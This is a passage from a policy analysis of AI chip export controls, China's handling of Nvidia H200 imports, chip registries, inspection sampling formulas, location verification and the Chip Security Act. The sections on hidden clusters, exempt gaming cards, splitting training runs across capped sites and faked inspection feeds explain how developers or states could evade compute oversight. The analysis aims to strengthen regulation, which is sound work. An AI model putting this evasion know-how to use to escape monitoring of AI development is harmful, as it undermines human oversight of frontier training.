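China's treatment of the H200 is a better test, because the H200 is much more useful than the H20. Tang and Tran estimate that it is about six times as powerful. The US rule of January 2026 attached conditions to each licence. Shipments to China could not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American customers, and sellers had to screen buyers, restrict resale and disclose anyone who would use the chips remotely. The H200 had no built-in controls to enforce these conditions, because Nvidia's location software works only on the newer Blackwell chips.

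By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia H200 chips. Beijing then became the obstacle, because every purchase also needed approval from China's main planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers grow.

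About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Since an H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, those chips had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes Nvidia's new management as noticeably more cautious about China.

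### Distrust, price or industrial policy?

Price can't explain why China turned to its own chips. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier and nearly three times the American price. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the server, while enough Huawei Ascend 950DTs to do the same amount of arithmetic cost roughly $40,000, without servers. The H200 price is one person's account of an asking price, and Ascends are scarce too, but sellers would be unlikely to ask so much if Chinese companies preferred the domestic product.

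Chinese companies don't seem to distrust American chips much either. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with the export rules. The order is worth over $35 billion at list price and is for twice as many chips as Huawei was expected to make in the year.

The Chinese government's conduct, by contrast, fits industrial policy best. Officials reportedly allowed limited purchases of the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running models, where an Ascend is a reasonable substitute. Tang and Tran cite reports that companies also had to buy a minimum quantity of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio, before importing foreign ones. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) expected the H200 to ease the shortage of training chips temporarily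 without changing China's goal of self-sufficiency. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes a similar view in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Fear of hidden features fits the evidence less well. A government that believed the H200 could spy on its users would not let ByteDance have 10,000 of them, or encourage the company to run the others abroad. Buyers can also distrust a supplier because they fear being cut off. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and changed its rules on the H200 within the following year. That record gives buyers reason to worry about depending on American chips, even if they don't suspect that the chips contain a secret switch.

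This second fear supports industrial policy, and built-in controls would make it worse. An export ban stops new deliveries, but the chips already in China keep working. An expiring licence would let Washington stop those as well. China would therefore probably resist a chip with a real off-switch more strongly than it has resisted chips so far. Removing the controls would not win back the Chinese market, however, since Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of chips that had none.

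### Would controls cost American firms their customers?

Nvidia has argued that built-in controls would push buyers towards unrestricted products. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, and told investors that Nvidia's share of it had fallen from 95% to zero. Each customer that leaves also helps a rival, because the customer's engineers write software for the rival's chips and have less reason to come back.

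Tang and Tran argue more generally that stricter checks on users make a foreign government worry more about espionage, which gives it a reason to build its own computing industry. If it succeeds, the United States loses the influence that made the checks possible. Chatham House adds that America's allies have watched its policy change repeatedly and should be careful about relying on AI systems that they don't control.

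Supporters of controls reply that Nvidia can sell everything it makes. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company's revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and that it expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. The licensed sales to China were 2% of that quarter's revenue, and the forecast included none. The January rule also required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, which would have been pointless if there were chips to spare.

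This reply is strong while the shortage lasts, but it is little help in predicting what would happen in a slump, when a manufacturer would need every customer and buyers could be choosy. Direct sales to China also exclude Chinese demand that reaches Nvidia through other countries. Technopolis News reports that critics trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China.

The other reply is that controls can open markets that would otherwise stay closed. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how this might work. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that they will end up in China, though it exempts many American-owned companies. It also requires one for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's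 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, far more than the $2.4 billion in quarterly sales that it gave up in China.

If a Malaysian data centre could prove that its chips had stayed in Malaysia, the US government would have less reason to refuse a licence. Existing technology can nearly provide that proof. Tang and Tran's working group put the precision of early location checks at a few hundred miles, and Kuala Lumpur is more than a thousand miles from the Chinese mainland. Without a governed chip, such a buyer may get no American chip at all, and a few per cent of logging overhead would be a minor drawback by comparison.

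Location checks wouldn't satisfy the other half of the rule, though. A chip can stay in Malaysia while a company in Beijing uses it full-time. To rule this out, the data centre would have to show who its customers are, which is more intrusive and depends more on the operator's records than on the chip. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted by Technopolis News, thinks the rule may push some of these data centres towards other chipmakers.

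Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence should provide better evidence than any of these precedents. Those companies are commercial buyers, and most have no government telling them to buy domestic chips. They can also switch to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs, if those come without the same condition. The requirement is new, and we will need at least several quarters of orders to see whether many of them leave Nvidia.

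## Can regulators find or block large clusters of unconstrained chips?

Nvidia can make its customers run tracking software, but a developer who wants to avoid the rules will look for chips that work without it. To stop that developer, a regulator would have to find those chips some other way or make it hard to collect enough of them. Most proposals start with a list of known chips, and how complete it has to be depends on how inspectors would use it.

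### How many chips inspectors would have to check

In Shavit's logging design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training. A large run leaves snapshots on hundreds or thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one to detect the run, so they can check chips at random. They confirm the chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic security, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that is very hard to hide.

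The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, s, is

s = (M ÷ T) × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | FLOP one H100 can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
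| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| M | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% |

The run needs about 115,000 days of work from an H100 at full speed, so an owner who spreads it over a year needs 314 chips, or about 0.3% of the 100,000. Each of the 314 has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot within thirty days, so q is just under 0.3%. One inspection will almost certainly find nothing, but the chance that 771 inspections all miss is only 10%. Doing that many in a year means inspecting about 63 chips a month.

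Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the owner's chips. The table gives the inspections needed each year.

| Size of run | Owner of 1,000 H100s | Owner of 100,000 | Owner of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
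| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Shavit assumes the chips run at full speed, which is the worst case for inspectors because the owner then needs the fewest chips. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, about 310 inspections a year would be enough instead of 771. The 771 figure also assumes that the run continues to twice the legal threshold, because a snapshot from before the run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation. To catch a run that only just reaches the threshold, a regulator would put half the threshold into the formula, which doubles the inspections to about 1,540.

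Several owners might also each lend a few chips to the same run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from it. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

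The world's stock has since grown to about 50 million H100-equivalents, which would require nearly 390 inspectors by the same method. If the stock doubled every year, the number of inspectors needed would pass 6,000 after four years with a fixed threshold, but would stay at nearly 390 if the threshold rose as fast as the stock.

### The chips that inspectors never sample

C includes only the chips the regulator knows about, so inspectors could check every one of them each month and still miss a training run on hidden chips. Shavit accepts that unmonitored chips set a lower limit on the size of run the system can reliably detect.

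Suppose a developer has 10,000 unregistered chips like the H100 and runs them at 40% of full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

With that many chips missing, inspectors can't rule out any run smaller than 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore be unenforceable against this developer, but a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would remain enforceable until one developer had nearly 290,000 missing chips.

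A careful evader would keep the hidden cluster completely separate from its registered chips. If the developer also owned 100,000 registered chips and added 1,000 of them to the run, total computing would rise by only 10%, but at 771 inspections a year, inspectors would have about a three-in-four chance of finding an incriminating snapshot before the 100 days were over.

The registry therefore has to be extremely accurate to support a low threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP in ninety days takes 3,200 H100s, which is about six in every 100,000 of the world's H100-equivalents. A regulator can't rule out that missing chips will end up in a secret cluster, even though not all of them will.

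### Registries and factory oversight

Shavit would start the registry at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size required for efficient AI training. Inspectors could count the chips each factory makes, perhaps by filming key machines continuously, as nuclear inspectors do with fuel. Governments could detect new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment.

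The wafers then go to other companies for cutting and packaging. Each company would be responsible for what it received, and the last holder would have to explain any loss. When a finished chip reached its owner, the registry would link the chip's permanent identification number to that owner, who would report any later sale or damage. Random inspections would test the registry as well as the logs, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't produce it.

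Regulators could also use factory counts to estimate how many chips are missing, by subtracting the registered and scrapped chips from the number produced. But the count would have to be very accurate. Nvidia is expected to produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so an error of 1% would be 59,000 chips, each on average as powerful as about four H100s. Defective dies are an obvious source of error, since a factory discards many of them and someone could record a working die as defective.

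Aarne and Petrie propose a similar system for an international agreement based on flexHEG. An international body would keep registers of chip factories, AI-relevant chips and relevant data centres. Inspectors would visit factories to confirm that new chips contain genuine guarantee processors, and data centres to confirm that nobody is stockpiling chips without them. The body would have to define which chips are relevant to AI and revise that definition as technology changes.

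Aarne and Petrie want a census of chips already sold. It could cover most of the stock quickly, because five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. The other owners would be much harder to count. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that many AI chips pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Each company in the chain may know only its own customer.

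Even a correct registry entry may not show who controls a chip. C4ADS investigated who owned an importer of $4.6 billion of chips, and found that restricted chips were also reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian trading hubs. Registries would need to record the buyer's ultimate owner, which shell companies are set up to conceal.

### Cluster caps and the exemption for gaming cards

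Aarne and Petrie would also cap the number of unconstrained chips that an owner can put in one cluster. Suppose the cap is 1,000 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, such a cluster would perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 10^25 threshold.

A cap on each site would not be enough, because low-communication training lets several sites share a training run. Ten capped sites could deliver the equivalent of about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even after the estimated efficiency loss from splitting the run. The cap would have to apply to the combined total of all the sites an owner controls, which again requires the registry to identify the real owner.

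Consumer GPUs are a separate problem because people own so many of them. Aarne and Petrie would exempt them because home computers are unlikely to train a leading model together, and because inspectors should find any cards that someone gathers in a data centre.

Experience with decentralised training supports the first reason, at least for models near the frontier. The second reason depends on whether inspectors can find the building. An exempt card isn't in the registry, so nobody would notice that 9,600 of them had gone to the same warehouse. The exemption would work better if it applied only to cards in homes and offices, and if any large collection counted towards the owner's cap. Distributors could report bulk orders, although a patient buyer could split an order between several sellers.

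Shavit considered what regulators could do if training on consumer chips became practical for rule-breakers: search for data centres, regulate the powerful switches that connect large clusters, or permanently attach each card to a host processor that does the monitoring. Controls on switches look weak now, because ordinary office equipment could connect the warehouse's cards. Host processors might work for new cards but would end the exemption, since gamers would have to buy them too.

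The case for the exemption is therefore strong if the threshold rises with the compute used to train frontier models. If the threshold stays fixed at 10^25 FLOP, the exemption leaves a gap that regulators can close only by searching for the buildings that house the chips.

### Searching for power, heat and people

A hidden cluster still needs electricity. Allowing for cooling and the rest of the servers, 3,200 H100s use about 3 megawatts, while the 9,600 gaming cards that could replace them use nearly 8. The cards are therefore easier to spot than accelerators doing the same work. But both clusters use far less power than Huawei's data centre at Horinger, where the computing equipment alone uses 170 megawatts, and plenty of ordinary factories use several megawatts.

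Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses, so a government can look for unexplained demand at home, but it can't easily do this in a rival country. Power use also doesn't show what the chips are doing, or even whether the customer has AI chips, since a cryptocurrency mine has a similar demand.

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and cooling equipment is often visible from above. But when Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Horinger, a huge site it already knew about, the top of its range was four times the bottom. Finding an unknown 3-megawatt site would be much harder, especially if its owner put it inside a working factory or an existing data centre.

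Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear weapons programmes. An agency might learn of a secret cluster from purchase records, intercepted messages or an employee. These sources don't depend on the building's size, though a larger project involves more people who might talk.

There seem to be no published error rates for finding hidden AI clusters from their power use, heat or intelligence reports. The nearest evidence comes from chip smuggling, where court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody knows whether the share of schemes still undiscovered is closer to 50% or 90%. However, a running cluster might leave more traces than the shipments that smuggling investigators look for.

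Regulators searching at home can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, but failing to flag hidden clusters would be a more serious problem. Suppose five of 10,000 possible sites contain a hidden cluster. A screening method that flags 90% of the hidden clusters and 1% of the innocent sites would produce about 105 leads, four or five of them real, and an agency with a few hundred inspectors could visit them all. If the method flagged only 20% of the hidden clusters, four of the five would probably remain undetected however many inspectors there were. False alarms would do more harm under a treaty, because each wrong accusation would make the other side less patient.

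### What location verification can and can't find

Location verification is a way to detect chips that have moved from where they should be. CSET published the fullest assessment of it in September 2026, comparing five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite navigation, the structure of the network around the chip, or timed replies to trusted servers (ping-based verification).

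CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only ping-based verification and physical inspections passed. The others were not secure enough, and some had further faults. For example, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an operator could stage a video inspection or use AI to create a false feed.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, Feldgoise says in the interview with Tavenner. CSET recommends using pings to produce leads and sending inspectors to follow them up.

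CSET expects a "non-trivial" cost, which sounds higher than IAPS's estimate of under $1 million (about the price of 32 H200s). The assessments probably differ partly because CSET proposes a larger system. A third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would run the servers, a single organisation would track where every chip should be, and inspectors would investigate anomalies. IAPS's figure covers only the software scheme.

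CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first. After a testing period, BIS could require the best one or leave the choice open.

Pings have serious limits even for chips in the scheme. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay is enough to add 20 miles to the estimated distance. Pings therefore couldn't reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the border in Johor. They also can't show who is using a chip, or for what.

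An adversary with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract the key that identifies it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It would have to be almost as accurate on a very large scale, because an error rate of 0.1% would misidentify 100 chips in every 100,000.

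Location verification cannot detect chips outside the scheme. If an enrolled chip stops responding to challenges, the regulator has a reason to investigate, but a gaming card, a Huawei Ascend or an accelerator that nobody enrolled never receives a challenge. A warehouse could hold 10,000 of these chips without the scheme detecting them, even next door to a data centre that passes every check.

The scheme can still reduce the supply of hidden chips by making new accelerators harder to divert. Feldgoise says in Tavenner's interview that the extra expense could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds may provide some evidence, though Voltgrid News reports that the company hasn't announced a start date or a penalty for refusing.

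### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks law. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed, revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Because the rule covers such transfers, it could apply to an old chip already abroad when its owner sells it. Regular audits at the buyer's site would count as a mechanism, as would ping-based verification or periodic statements from a trusted American company that still controls the chips. An unconstrained chip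 could therefore comply, since the mechanism need not be inside the chip.

The amendment also sets out what it does not direct the commerce secretary to do:

- require a kill switch, or a feature that stops the chip working outside a set area;
- require physical changes to the hardware for location checks;
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States;
- cover chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

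The last item leaves out ordinary gaming cards. An earlier draft before the House Rules Committee defined the covered chips by their export-control categories and let the secretary decide whether to exclude such cards. Excluding chips in the United States leaves out even more computing power, since about 72% of what manufacturers have sold since 2022 is there.

The text would let the secretary keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and current user, which would begin a registry. The secretary could also waive the requirements if foreign chips without such mechanisms were putting American companies at a disadvantage. A waiver would require a finding that the rules unduly burdened competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had failed to solve the problem. Congress would get thirty days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

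So the drafters expected that buyers might turn to chips without controls, and their remedy was to drop the controls. This would protect American sales, but a regulator would no longer be able to track the chips that the controls had covered.

Supporters present the bill as a modest measure. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* approves of letting companies choose their own method and notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that these checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That assurance is weaker for Huizenga's text, which lets the government keep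 its own record of where the chips are and who uses them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, and had resisted endorsing the bill.

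Other critics doubt tracking would achieve its aim. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, calls the proposal unviable and warns it could do more harm than good. John Villasenor, a UCLA professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace (*Why would the US location track AI chips*, 2025) that tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. CSET's proposal suggests they can't, because someone still has to investigate when a chip fails its check.

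The bill has done well in Congress so far. The House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December 2026. Huang (2026) told the same committee that day that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*).

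On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. A former White House official told them the bill would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The licence would cover remote use, which location checks can't detect.

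If the final law keeps the timetable in Huizenga's amendment and takes effect in December 2026, the first rules would be due by the end of 2027. The secretary would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them.

### Which evaders would the costs deter?

Likely evaders differ greatly in what they can spend and what they stand to lose. Ansari distinguishes commercial evaders from states with far greater resources. Criminal and other private groups have neither a large company's business to protect nor a state's control over its territory.

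A large AI company is the easiest to deter. It could afford the $63 million of gaming cards for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but it would have to hide the project from auditors, electricity suppliers and its own staff. If caught, it might lose its licence to operate thousands of legal chips, which could be a much larger loss than the value of the cluster. Even a modest chance of detection would outweigh the savings from avoiding a few per cent of logging overhead. A secret run would make sense only if the company expected an enormous advantage from the forbidden model.

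A criminal group probably couldn't afford to spend $63 million before paying for servers and power, and recruiting engineers would increase its risk of discovery. Inspections and caps would make large collections of chips harder to buy and house, but they would do little to stop the group from fine-tuning an open-weight model on a hundred gaming cards, which is cheaper and might serve its purpose just as well.

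The $128 million cost of 6,400 Ascends would not deter a state, and buying them would be easier than tampering with thousands of governed chips. A state also controls its electricity companies and can keep foreign inspectors out, so registries and power monitoring would work against it only if it had agreed to let outsiders check them.

A state that wants to match the frontier would find it harder to keep its cluster secret. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $4 billion over four years and use nearly 100 megawatts, and leading clusters are already larger than that. Foreign intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. The risk that rivals would respond by abandoning the agreement and racing ahead might deter the state.

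### Does the chance to build a registry disappear?

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, warns against delay because chips are harder to track once they have left the factory. If the stock of chips doubles every year, a census at the start of 2028 would have to trace about 100 million H100-equivalents, compared with 50 million a year earlier.

Other researchers give reasons to be less worried, though they weren't replying to Barnett. Gomes would govern only new computing power, and Shavit also expects old chips to matter less over time. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could tolerate small amounts of unregistered computing.

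These answers hold only if regulators update the rules as frontier AI advances. If the threshold stays fixed, Barnett's concern remains, because each year of delay adds to the number of chips that inspectors may never find.

Governments could start registering new chips now, so that fewer go unrecorded while they decide what to build into chips and what those chips must log or report. A registry needs serial numbers, sales records and inspectors, all of which already exist. Huizenga's amendment would allow the United States to register exported chips, but it excludes chips kept in the United States, which has the largest stock of any country.
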